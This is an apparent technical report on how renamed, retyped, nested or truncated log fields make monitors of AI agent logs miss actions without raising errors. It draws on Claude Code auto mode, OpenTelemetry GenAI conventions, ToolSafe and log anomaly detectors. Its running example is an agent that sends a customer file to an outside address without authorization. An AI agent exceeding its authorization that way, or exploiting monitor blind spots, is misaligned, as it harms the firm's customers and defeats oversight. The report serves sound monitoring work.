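# How changes in log format and schema break AI monitors of agent logs

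## What a monitor of agent logs reads, and how the record changes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to do things like run shell commands, query databases, edit files and send mail. The software around the model keeps a record of the run, called the agent log. It holds the messages, the tool calls (structured requests to run a function, each with a name and arguments), the results, and metadata such as times and identifiers. The ordered log of a single run is a trace, also called a "trajectory" in some papers. A busy agent produces far more logs than anyone will read, so its owners use a monitor, which is any rule, trained classifier or language model that reads agent logs and flags conduct for blocking or review.

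The monitor reads only the record, and changes to software can alter that record. For example, a developer might rename a field, a vendor might release a new version of an interface, or someone might set a length limit to save storage. The monitor may then return a different verdict, or none, even though the agent behaves as before. Schema drift is a change over time in a record's schema (the agreed names, types and nesting of its fields) that the reader was not built to handle. Format drift is a change in how the same fields are written out, such as their order, delimiters or file type.

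Few published experiments test how changes in log format and schema break monitors of agent logs, so much of the evidence comes from related systems. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) list schema drift among the partial failures that an agent should withstand, and observe that current agent frameworks rarely let testers inject such faults on purpose. This is one reason for the lack of experiments on monitors, because although the paper is about agents, testing a monitor requires much the same tools.

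### From the action to the verdict

Suppose a firm's email addresses end in ourfirm.example. A user asks the firm's agent to email a supplier a short delivery summary. The agent writes the email, attaches customers.csv, and sends it to lee@outside.example. The user authorised the email, but nobody authorised sending the customer file.

The model emits a tool call naming a function, send_email, with some arguments, and the agent program runs the function. Logging code then has to record the call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes one way to do this. Its Python package replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" event with the method's name, a summary of the arguments and a timestamp, then calls the original method. It then writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the method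 failed. Every event carries the same envelope of identifiers, time and agent name. One email produces at least two events, and because the wrapper logs only a summary of the arguments, the log contains the recipient's outside address only if the summarising function keeps it.

AgentTrace then writes some events to a local file, with one JSON record per line, and exports events to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry that has itself changed how it records tool calls. On export, the package leaves plain values unchanged, turns structured values into JSON strings "when necessary", and turns unknown objects into their text representations. The same argument can therefore be an object in the file and a quoted string in the export. Records of the agent's interactions with outside systems go mainly to OpenTelemetry, and copying them to the file is optional, so a monitor that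 reads only the file could miss them.

An adapter sits between the store and the monitor. This code parses raw logs and prepares the monitor's input. Huo and colleagues say adapters are needed because raw agent logs lack standards and analysis tools need a standard representation. They describe a full step of a trace as containing the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the resulting observation. Few adapters pass all of that on. *Auto-mode classifier flow*, the documentation of an extension for the Pi agent, describes a small adapter in full. It sends a language model the project's instructions, then a transcript, then the latest action, written as the tool's name followed by its arguments in JSON. It cuts each piece of user text and visible assistant text at 2,000 characters, truncates the arguments too, and leaves out what the tools returned. The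 adapter's last step is to write the record out as text, which is called serialization. The monitor then produces a verdict.

### One email in three forms

Here is the call with its arguments as an object:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "lee@outside.example",
               "body": "As discussed",
               "attachment": "customers.csv"}}
```

The same call with the arguments as a quoted string:

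```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": "{\"to\": \"lee@outside.example\", \"body\": \"As discussed\", \"attachment\": \"customers.csv\"}"}
```

And in a newer version, where a maintainer has renamed the recipient field and moved it deeper:

```json
{"schema_version": 2,
 "name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"message": {"recipients": [{"address": "lee@outside.example"}],
                           "body": "As discussed",
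                           "attachment": "customers.csv"}}}
```

The object and the quoted string are both in common use. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents the object under the name "input", and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, calls it "arguments". OpenAI's guide to function calling documents the string, which the developer's code must parse before use. The newer version is made up but realistic. Under the Model Context Protocol, every tool has its own input schema, and the set of available tools may change over time.

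A fixed rule is code that tests stated conditions. For example, a rule might flag send_email whenever arguments.to holds an address outside ourfirm.example. This rule depends on the exact name, place and type of that field, and it works correctly on the object form. On the quoted string, the result depends on the programming language. Python raises an exception when code tries to read a "to" entry from a string. JavaScript returns "undefined" and continues, so a rule that begins "if there is a recipient and..." lets the email through. The nested version has no arguments.to, so a rule that tolerates missing fields also lets that email through.

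Searching the raw text instead of the fields only partly helps. A search for `"to":` fails on the quoted string, where a backslash precedes each inner quotation mark. A search for any address outside the firm works on all three forms, but it also matches when an outside address appears only in the body. Deployed products can also depend on exact wording. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that the user's permission rules match commands as written, and warns that in one mode the agent can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

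A trained classifier is fitted to labelled past records and depends on new records resembling them. Some classifiers take a table of features, such as the recipient's domain and whether there is an attachment. If the adapter can't find the recipient, it fills in a default value, and the score drops if that default appeared mostly with harmless mail in training. Other classifiers take the text itself, so the backslashes and the unfamiliar "recipients" change their input directly. Both kinds still return a score, but nobody can predict which way it will move without running the classifier on both forms of the record and comparing the results.

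The prompted language model, a general model given written instructions and the serialized record, seems the least likely of the three to break, because every form of the record contains the address as text and a capable model can read it. But it still depends on the adapter and on instructions that match the record it gets. If the adapter fills a template's recipient line from `arguments.to`, that line is empty for the nested version, and the model can't recover an address it didn't receive. Whether layout alone changes the model's judgement when all the content is present is a separate empirical question.

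### What one deployed monitor receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in some detail the input to a monitor that replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky command. Anthropic calls the monitor a classifier, but in this report's terms it is a prompted language model. It reads the live transcript before the action runs, rather than a stored log, though both contain the same messages and tool calls. A fast first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding.

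In the original design, both stages get only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision with a line like "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It strips out tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them, for instance in a fetched web page. Adding assistant messages and tool results made the monitor perform worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the user's messages.

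In the email case, the monitor gets the request for a delivery summary and the call with its address and attachment name, but not the rows of the file. A name like customers.csv probably gives the monitor enough to go on, but export_3.csv would give it much less. Anthropic openly accepts a similar limitation: if the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

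Two measures describe how well such a monitor performs: recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Anthropic reports the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
| 52 real overeager actions | 93.4% recall | 83% recall |
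| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 98.2% recall | 94.3% recall |

Fifty-two cases is a small set, and 17% of it is about nine misses. The causes of those misses are more informative than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent. The user's messages are therefore among the most important parts of the record for this monitor. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the monitor re-reads any boundary the user has stated, such as "don't push", from the transcript at every check. If Claude Code compacts a long conversation and the message stating a boundary is removed, the monitor can lose that boundary.

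The monitor's input has also changed since the first design. It now includes the project's standing instruction file and, before some destructive commands, the state of the repository, but it no longer includes read-only tool calls such as file reads. Part of this change came from an exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, including whether a repository is public, and that the miss rate across the attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. This is direct evidence that the contents of the record affect recall on a real agent monitor. It doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because Anthropic added information and new rules at the same time, and none of its published figures compare two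 formats of the same events.

### Kinds of change

Most changes to an agent log belong to one of a handful of types, and the email shows each of them.

| Change | In the email record | Does it lose information? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | "attachment" comes before "to"; or the log lists the sending before the reading of the file | Not for fields. For events, yes, unless good timestamps remain |
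| Renaming | "to" becomes "recipient" | No |
| Retyping | The arguments object becomes a quoted string | No, if the string is whole |
| Nesting | "to" moves into message.recipients | Normally no |
| Splitting or merging | The agent's sentence and its call become two records, or the reverse | No, if identifiers link the pieces |
| Truncation | The log keeps only the start of the body | Yes |
| New version | Several of the above at once | Depends on the version |

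The column on information shows which repair a change needs. If a change only rearranges the record, a better adapter restores everything, including for events already stored. Neither an adapter nor a better monitor can recover lost information, so someone has to fix the logging, and events recorded between the change and the fix stay incomplete.

Claude Code's telemetry has real examples of nearly every type. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the log stores tool arguments as a JSON string, cuts individual values at 512 characters and limits the whole string to about 4,000. Anthropic applies the same limits in the logs of Cowork, another of its agent products. If the agent had pasted the customer rows into the body of the email instead of attaching the file, a polite opening paragraph could have used up most of the 512 characters, and a monitor reading this log would have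 seen what looked like an ordinary letter to a supplier. The log includes arguments only when argument logging is switched on. By default, Claude Code leaves them out, and the event records little more than which tool ran and for how long.

Each event has a sequence number, but the numbering restarts with every new process, so a later event in a resumed session can have a lower number than an earlier one. A monitor that sorted by number could place the email before the file read that supplied its attachment. Anthropic tells readers to sort by time and use the number only to break ties. Claude Code also splits a single model response into several transcript entries, one for each block of content.

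Nesting can lose data as well as rearrange it. The telemetry has a field called "prompt", which holds the user's text, and another called "prompt.id". Some storage backends treat the dot as nesting and build an object named "prompt" with "id" inside it. The text and the object then have the same name, and the text can be lost. This happens in the storage backend, which may be outside the control of both the agent's maker and the monitor's author. Anthropic's remedy was to send the text a second time as "prompt_text".

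Tools are often renamed for routine reasons. Two tool servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the Model Context Protocol recommends that programs combining several servers distinguish such tools, for instance by adding a server identifier before the name. send_email might then become mail_send_email, and a rule keyed to the old name would no longer match.

A single version change can combine several of these changes. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes the move from Chat Completions, an interface for the company's models, to the newer Responses interface. In the old format, a tool call is part of a message in a list called "choices". The new format has no "choices" list; the call is a separate item of type "function_call" in a list called "output", next to separate items for reasoning and text. The call therefore has a new location and label, and the old message is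 split into several items. Teams don't always choose when to switch. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra requires the new interface for tool calling, so a developer who wanted only a better model also gets a record with a different structure.

What a field records can also change while the schema stays the same. Claude Code used to attach the name of a tool server to every model request that followed a call to that server. Since version 2.1.222, it attaches the name only to requests that consumed the tool's result. The field's name, type and position did not change, so a check of names and types would not detect the difference. Anthropic warns that dashboards that sum the field will show a sudden drop after the upgrade.

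### Loud failures and silent ones

A failure is loud if it causes a visible error or stoppage, such as an exception, a rejected record or a blocked action. It is silent if no error appears and the monitor keeps returning verdicts or raises no alerts. Any of the changes above can cause either kind of failure, depending on a few lines of code in the adapter.

Anthropic's documentation says that if Claude Code can't read its monitor's verdict, which can happen when a company's proxy rewrites the response, it denies the action rather than run it unreviewed. These denials are irritating, so people notice the failure. Logging code, for good reasons, tends to let the agent continue when logging fails. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that logging failures never block the agent, and if export breaks, records still go to the local file. A monitor that reads only the remote store then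 receives no records to check.

Adapters often stop reporting an agent's actions because they treat a missing list as an empty one. OpenAI's sample code for the old interface correctly does this with the list of tool calls, since a model's reply may not contain any. But an adapter that treats a missing "choices" list the same way will read every record in the new format as a reply in which the agent did nothing, so no rule will be triggered.

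The cost is easy to work out. Suppose 8% of harmful events arrive in a version that the adapter drops, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest:

recall = (1 − 0.08) × 0.90 = 0.828

Recall falls from 90% to 82.8%. Of 1,000 harmful events, the monitor now flags 828 instead of 900, so misses rise from 100 to 172. The 8% is an assumption, but the 90% is realistic. In the test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands. The calculation also assumes that the dropped events are as easy to catch as the others. Recall falls to 82% if the monitor would have caught all 80 of them, and stays at 90% if it would have missed them all.

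The usual dashboards will not show this. If harmless events arrive in the new version at the same rate, the adapter drops 8% of those too. The false positive rate then falls from 0.4% to 0.37%, so the monitor appears to have improved slightly. A test set saved in the old format still gives 90%.

Suppose instead that the adapter raises an error and blocks whatever it can't parse. Recall is then 90.8%, because the monitor stops all 80 unreadable harmful events as well as the 828 it detects. The false positive rate rises from 0.4% to about 8.4%, which means roughly twenty times as many interrupted tasks. That looks far worse, but users will complain within the hour and somebody will fix the problem the same day.

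Recall can also hide a change in the monitor when no events are missing from the log. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful events, the monitor flags 30 it used to miss and misses 30 it used to flag after a format change. Recall stays the same, even though 60 verdicts depended on the format. The flip rate, which is the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the format changes, would show this as 6%. Measuring it requires the same events in both formats, which ordinary production logs don't provide.

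## Two changes in how agents' tool calls are recorded

OpenTelemetry, the open standard to which AgentTrace exports its events, has changed its format for model and tool calls several times since 2024. The project publishes numbered versions, so anyone can compare old and new records. The second change, which is less well documented, is that newer models emit tool calls as structured objects, whereas agents used to write them as plain text. The evidence on OpenTelemetry comes from its documentation and from people who work with telemetry, while the evidence on text calls comes from a test of guard models around live agents. None of this evidence comes from testing a monitor on stored agent logs, although such a monitor would read the same kinds of record.

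### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry has a transport protocol, which carries records from a program to a store, and a set of "semantic conventions", which define the names, types and meanings of the fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry and still disagree about what a model call means. The transport protocol still delivers records whose fields have been renamed, so the change may not cause an error before the records reach the monitor.

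Most of the records that matter here are spans, which cover one operation from start to finish and carry named values called attributes. An event records something that happened at one moment. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with calls to models, then added agents, tools, the Model Context Protocol and the scores evaluators give to outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists standard names for operations, including "chat" for a model call, "invoke_agent" for running an agent and "execute_tool" for running a tool.

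The conventions leave out message content by default because it often contains personal data. A team can choose to include the content in the record itself, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference in the record. Greptime, which sells a telemetry database, says most teams end up using a separate store in production. As with Claude Code's telemetry, the default record shows that the agent ran send_email but omits the arguments.

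### What changed after version 1.36

Up to version 1.36, the conventions called for one event per message. Version 1.37 replaced those events with three attributes that each hold a whole list: gen_ai.system_instructions, gen_ai.input.messages and gen_ai.output.messages. A library can put them on the span or in a single new event. According to Greptime, the old events filled long conversations with many small records that were hard to query and link together. Version 1.37 also replaced gen_ai.system, which named the model's provider, with gen_ai.provider.name.

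Here is the email call as an older event, with most fields left out:

```json
{"event_name": "gen_ai.choice",
 "attributes": {"gen_ai.system": "openai"},
 "body": {"message": {"tool_calls": [
   {"id": "call_7", "type": "function",
    "function": {"name": "send_email",
                 "arguments": "{\"to\": \"lee@outside.example\", \"attachment\": \"customers.csv\"}"}}]}}}
```

And the same call in the newer form:

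```json
{"event_name": "gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.provider.name": "openai",
   "gen_ai.output.messages": [
     {"role": "assistant", "parts": [
       {"type": "tool_call", "id": "call_7", "name": "send_email",
        "arguments": {"to": "lee@outside.example",
                      "attachment": "customers.csv"}}]}]}}
```

Suppose the monitor's owner wrote this query a year ago to collect every outgoing email for review:

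```sql
SELECT time, body FROM agent_log
WHERE event_name = 'gen_ai.choice'
  AND attributes['gen_ai.system'] = 'openai'
  AND body LIKE '%send_email%';
```

It finds the first record but not the second, where all three conditions fail: the event has a new name, gen_ai.system is absent, and the content has moved out of the body. In SQL, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, so the database leaves the row out without raising an error. The owner gets an empty table, just as they would on a day without any email. For the same reason, a rule that looks for unapproved providers by selecting rows where gen_ai.system is *not* 'openai' also skips every new record.

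In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes the same failure in dashboards, where mismatched names produce zeros and no errors.

Changing the field name in a query only partly repairs it, because a value changed too. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's register of fields, records of xAI's models had "xai" in the old field and have "x_ai" in the new one. A query with only the field name changed therefore works for OpenAI but fails for xAI. The register also renames the counts of prompt and completion tokens, and lists two older content fields, gen_ai.prompt and gen_ai.completion, as removed with no replacement. Tool arguments should now be an object, but a span may still hold them as a JSON string where the software doesn't support structured values, so a monitor built for the new format has to accept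 both types.

Later releases kept adding to the format, as Greptime sets out:

| Version | Main additions for agents | A possible problem for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | Definitions of the available tools, details of each call | An adapter that copies a fixed list of fields drops the new ones |
| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol | The same kind of call can have a different span name |
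| 1.40 | A span for document retrieval | A rule that knows only model and tool spans ignores retrieval |
| 1.41 | Tool name required in the span name; separate kinds for remote and in-process agents | A rule that looks for a span named exactly "execute_tool" finds nothing |

The additions for the Model Context Protocol are the most likely to break a rule about tools. An ordinary tool span has a name such as "execute_tool get-weather", but a call through the protocol can appear as "tools/call get-weather". A rule that looks for "execute_tool" in the span's name would miss the second form, so it should check the operation field, which contains "execute_tool" in both cases. If another library already records the tool's execution, the protocol's library should add its fields to that span rather than create a second, so the span's name depends on what else the developer has installed. The tool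 server can also write its own span for the call, in which case a monitor that counts spans would count one action twice.

### Why one fleet can emit both versions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that a library already emitting version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep its old output by default during the transition. The library should also offer an environment variable, OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN. If a developer sets this to "gen_ai_latest_experimental", the library emits the newest version it supports and stops emitting the old one.

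Under this rule, upgrading a library shouldn't break anyone's queries, and a team can switch to the new format when its dashboards are ready. But an environment variable applies to one running program, so the people who run each agent make the choice, and they may not know who monitors it. The rule also covers only existing libraries, so a library written later can start with the new format. And because the opt-in value doesn't name a version, an ordinary library upgrade can change the records again after a team has opted in, even if the team's settings stay the same.

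Groves says it is almost as if there were two sets of conventions, and then shows that the real picture is messier. Some of the libraries in the talk, as of May 2026:

| Library or framework | What it emits |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's own Python package | An older format by default, the new one on opt-in |
| LiteLLM | The new format on opt-in, with the old gen_ai.system alongside |
| Pydantic AI, AWS Strands, Microsoft Agent Framework | The new format |
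| OpenLIT | Close to the new format, but with tool calls as attributes of the parent span |
| Spring AI | The right names, with every value as a string |
| OpenInference | Its own "llm." names, which also overwrite any standard names it receives |

Groves jokingly calls this ranking of the libraries "totally objective", but anyone can check what a library emits by looking at its raw records, as Groves recommends. OpenLIT's difference probably affects a monitor more than a renamed field does, because a rule that examines each execute_tool span has none to examine, even though the calls are in the log. Groves also warns that adding a wrapper to a framework that already emits OpenTelemetry can create duplicate spans.

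A partial migration is harder to notice than a complete one. If every agent moved to the new format overnight, the email query would return no results, and someone might investigate. If only one team in ten opts in, and the teams send similar amounts of email, the number of results falls by a tenth, which could be mistaken for a week with less email.

Whoever reads the records has to keep up with the changes. Traceloop, which makes the library OpenLLMetry, renamed many of its own fields to match the conventions and told users in its migration notes to update any queries, alerts or processors that filter on the old names. A careful reader would accept both forms while both are in use, taking gen_ai.provider.name if it is there, falling back on gen_ai.system if not, and translating the values that changed.

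### The 2026 move, and whether the conventions are stable

In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions out of its main collection and into a separate repository. OpenTelemetry (2026) created the repository on May 5, and Wang reports that version 1.42.0 of the main collection completed the move in June. The old pages now mark every field as "moved", which is easy to misread. Wang explains that the main collection lists the definitions as deprecated because they are now kept elsewhere, not because the project has dropped them. The move alone does not rename any fields in logs.

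The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions did not become stable in June 2026, so monitors could not yet expect the names to stay the same. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote on June 22 that the working group had stabilised them that month, but the front page of the project's repository in June showed "No releases published". Wang checked again on August 21 and found the conventions still at the status "Development", with no official release. Shah may have mistaken the move for a release. The article also presents gen_ai.system as part of the new standard, although the project had already replaced it.

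The June front page was also missing a schema URL, with only "TODO" under that heading. An OpenTelemetry record can use a schema URL to declare which version of the conventions it follows. An alarm for unknown versions needs a label like this, and without one a monitor has to guess the version from the fields it finds.

### From text calls to native function calls

Many early agents followed a pattern called ReAct, in which a model writes a line of reasoning, then an action, then waits for the result. The model wrote all of this as ordinary text, and the program around it searched the text for the action. In that format the email call looks like this:

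```
Thought: The supplier needs the delivery summary.
Action: send_email
Action Input: {"to": "lee@outside.example", "attachment": "customers.csv"}
```

With native function calling, the model's interface returns the tool's name and arguments as a structured object, so no program has to extract them from text. Developers now train models to call tools this way, and a model trained this way may not follow the older text format even when prompted to.

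In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared systems that check an agent's next step before it runs. One was ToolSafe, an earlier system with a guard model called TS-Guard. They tested each system with four models as the agent, on two benchmarks. Agent Security Bench pairs 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions, giving 2,040 cases, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests and still completes harmless ones. The results table has figures for ToolSafe with Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but ToolSafe's row for GPT-5.1 is blank.

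Sun and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left the scores out because the scores would have measured "a broken execution pipeline". ToolSafe runs a text-mode agent, and its parser looks for "Action:" followed by a word, then "Action Input:" followed by something in braces. GPT-5.1 often returned the arguments as bare JSON with no function name, or went straight to a final answer in prose. Neither matched the pattern, and when the parser finds no match, it returns an empty name and an empty set of arguments without raising an error. Most of the proposed calls therefore never ran, and the agent stopped after a few rounds.

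The parser can also fail when the model follows the format, because its pattern for tool names accepts letters, digits and underscores but not hyphens. Given "Action: get-weather", it would return "get" as the name and continue. Greptime's examples for the Model Context Protocol include hyphenated names, so a team could run into this bug just by connecting a new tool server.

Leaving the row blank was the right decision, because the false scores would have looked believable. An attack counts as successful only if the agent runs the attacker's tool, so an agent that can't run tools would score close to zero on both attacks and completed tasks. ToolSafe's published results with Gemini 2.5 Pro are similar. When the attacker's instruction was in the user's request, 4.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 7.3% of the original tasks. A reader who saw numbers like these for GPT-5.1 would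 have had no reason to suspect the parser.

The guard model itself seems to have coped with GPT-5.1. Sun and colleagues also put TS-Guard inside their own framework, TRIAD, which reads native calls, and there it produced ordinary results on Agent Security Bench:

| Set-up with GPT-5.1 | Attacks that succeed: instruction in the request / in a tool result | Original tasks completed: same two settings |
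|---|---|---|
| No guard | 71.9% / 27.4% | 36.3% / 70.4% |
| ToolSafe as published | no score | no score |
| TS-Guard inside TRIAD | 8.4% / 3.5% | 8.2% / 52.3% |
| Tri-Guard, the authors' own guard model, inside TRIAD | 17.4% / 11.4% | 72.4% / 72.8% |

TRIAD also changes what the agent is told after a warning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The comparison still suggests that the fault was in the code around the guard model, and that retraining TS-Guard would not have fixed it.

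Sun and colleagues use the failure to argue for their own competing system. They say that "most" calls went unexecuted but give no count, and they don't report how often the parser missed calls from the other three models. But the appendix includes the parser's code, and the failure follows directly from it. TRIAD also depends on format. It needs a structured call, so an older agent that writes its actions as text would need an adapter before TRIAD could check it.

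In ToolSafe, a tool runs only if the parser can read the call, so an unreadable call makes the agent useless but does no harm. A monitor that reads logs doesn't have that protection. If a team switches its agent to native calls but keeps a text parser like ToolSafe's in front of the monitor, the agent program still runs send_email, but the monitor receives only an empty name.

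## Anomaly detectors trained on logs whose messages later changed

Changes to log messages caused problems for monitors of ordinary software long before there were agents. Servers write their logs as lines of text, and engineers train models on old logs to find signs of faults in new ones. When developers later edit the messages, the models can become less accurate. Researchers have measured this effect since at least 2019, using labelled data and comparing scores from before and after the change. All the evidence in this section comes from server, supercomputer and cloud logs, not agent logs.

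### From a line of text to an alarm

A program writes a log line by filling values into a sentence that a developer typed into the code. Here is a line in the style of HDFS, the file storage part of the open-source system Hadoop, with made-up values:

```
Receiving block blk_42 src: /10.0.0.5:4000 dest: /10.0.0.7:5000
```

A log parser tries to recover the developer's sentence by replacing the values with a wildcard:

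```
Receiving block * src: * dest: *
```

The result is called a template. The parser usually has no access to the source code, so it has to guess which words are fixed and which are values. The detector then lists the templates for one job, such as those about a single file block, in order. If each template has a number, a job becomes a short sequence such as 5, 5, 5, 11, 9.

Older detectors count how often each template occurs in the sequence and feed the counts to a standard classifier. DeepLog, a neural detector, predicts a list of likely next templates from the ones so far and raises an alarm if the actual next template isn't on the list. It trains only on normal runs, so it needs no examples of faults.

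Now suppose a developer makes a message slightly clearer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, give this example from an online service at Microsoft:

```
Creating and opening new * channel factory
Creating and opening new * channel factory for bindingId *
```

Rewording a log message doesn't change how the service behaves, but the parser produces a new template with a new number. DeepLog can only predict templates from its training data, so it raises a false alarm every time the new message appears. A counting detector has no slot for the new template. If it ignores the template, the count for the old message drops to zero, as though the service had skipped a step. If the reworded message reports a fault, the detector may miss the fault.

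Edits like this are routine. In the Microsoft service, changed messages made up 30.3% of all log templates by the eighth version. Zhang and colleagues also compared logs from two days about a month apart and found that more than 90% of the sequences were new. A single added message, "Setting OCSSession as *", accounted for 84.2% of the new sequences, so one line of code had altered about three quarters of all the sequences a detector would receive.

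### LogRobust and the altered Hadoop logs

Zhang and colleagues built a detector called LogRobust to cope with such edits. It still uses a parser, but it represents each template by its meaning instead of a number. It drops punctuation, digits and very common words, then looks up each remaining word in FastText, a public collection of word vectors in which related words have similar vectors. The template's vector is a weighted average:

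V = (1/N) Σ wᵢvᵢ

N is the number of words, vᵢ is the vector of word i, and wᵢ is its weight, which is high for words that are frequent in this template and rare in others. The old and new channel factory messages share most of their words, so their vectors are close. A neural network then takes the sequence of vectors as input and learns which lines matter most.

For the main test, the team trained LogRobust on 6,000 normal and 6,000 faulty HDFS sequences. The test set had 50,000 normal and 1,000 faulty sequences, and the team replaced a chosen share of the log events with versions that had a few words added or removed. The older detectors can't accept new templates, so the team gave them one extra slot for all unknown templates. The table shows F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

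| Altered events | Logistic regression | Support vector machine (SVM) | Invariant mining | Principal component analysis (PCA) | LogRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a larger test set) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

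The same edits made logistic regression raise too many false alarms and made PCA miss most of the faults. At the 20% level, logistic regression still found 87% of the faulty sequences, but its precision was 6%, or roughly 13,600 false alarms for 870 correct ones. PCA's precision was still 82%, but it found only 41% of the faulty sequences, down from 66% at the 5% level. An on-call engineer would notice the false alarms within minutes but might never notice the missed faults.

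Silent failures also appeared in real logs. Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors on one day of the Microsoft service's logs from June 2018 and tested them on one day from July. LogRobust's F1 was 0.81 in the results table (the paper's introduction gives 0.84), and the other detectors scored between 0.39 and 0.52. The SVM's alarms were correct 99% of the time, but it found only 26% of the anomalies.

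The synthetic test favors LogRobust because adding or removing a few words leaves most of a message's meaning intact. When the messages changed much more, its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.48, and further training on the new logs raised it to 0.90. The training data also contained unusually many faults. *MoniLog* (Vervaet, 2023), a design paper from a French cloud provider, points out that faults are rare in practice, so a company would struggle to assemble a training set that is half faulty.

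### Errors that the parser adds

LogRobust depends on its parser, and parsers make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran Drain, one of the most accurate parsers, on 7,401 messages from the Microsoft service, and it parsed 18.6% of them incorrectly.

Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, examined how parsing errors affect anomaly detectors, using logs from two supercomputers, Blue Gene/L and Thunderbird. A parser may mistake a value for a fixed word and split one event into several templates, or mistake a fixed word for a value and merge different events. For example, the parser Drain turned "machine check enable", which is normal, and "machine check interrupt", which signals a fault, into the same template, "machine check *", so a detector that receives only the template can't tell them apart.

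Le and Zhang then corrected every wrong template in the Blue Gene/L logs by hand and reran two detectors. Averaged over four parsers, F1 improved by 25% for LogRobust and 29% for an SVM. With Drain, F1 before correction was 0.75 for LogRobust and 0.46 for the SVM, so relative gains of 25% and 29% would raise the scores to about 0.94 and 0.59.

It seems to follow that teams should choose the most accurate parser, but Khan, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*, found otherwise. They combined 13 parsers with seven detectors and found no strong correlation between the accuracy of the parser and that of the detector. What mattered was whether normal and faulty runs still looked different after parsing, a property they call distinguishability. If τ is the parser, N the set of normal runs and A the set of abnormal ones, the condition is:

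τ(N) ∩ τ(A) = ∅

One of the study's two usable datasets had only 54 runs, so the lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the number of combinations suggests. But the idea helps explain why some parsing errors harm a detector and others may not. Merging the two machine check messages can break the condition. Splitting one event into two lowers the parser's accuracy score but may not harm the detector if the parser splits the event the same way in training and in use, which may stop being true after a software update.

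### Detection without a parser

Le and Zhang's own remedy, NeuralLog, does away with the parser. It breaks each message into words and fragments of words, so that an unknown word like "datablockscanner" becomes "data", "block", "scan" and "ner". BERT, a pretrained language model, turns these into a vector, and a classifier reads the sequence of vectors. To find out where the benefit came from, Le and Zhang gave the same classifier different inputs from Blue Gene/L:

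| Input to the classifier | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Template numbers | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Meaning of the templates | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Meaning of the messages themselves | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain came from representing log events by their meaning instead of by number, which LogRobust had already done. Removing the parser helped less, and it made almost no difference on HDFS, which has only 29 kinds of event. NeuralLog also discards digits and punctuation, so it doesn't use the whole line either.

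These tests used earlier and later logs from the same machine. In *EvLog*, Huo, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead ran the same 22 workloads on two major versions each of Hadoop and Spark, a data processing system, while injecting 18 types of fault. Developers had reworded only 1.5% of the logging statements between the two Spark versions, but those statements produced 8.75% of the log lines.

EvLog, their detector, also works without a parser. It turns each line into a vector and groups similar lines, so a reworded message usually joins the group of its older version. It then learns from normal lines alone to place them near a central point, and it flags any line that lands too far away. Here are the results for detectors trained on Spark 2:

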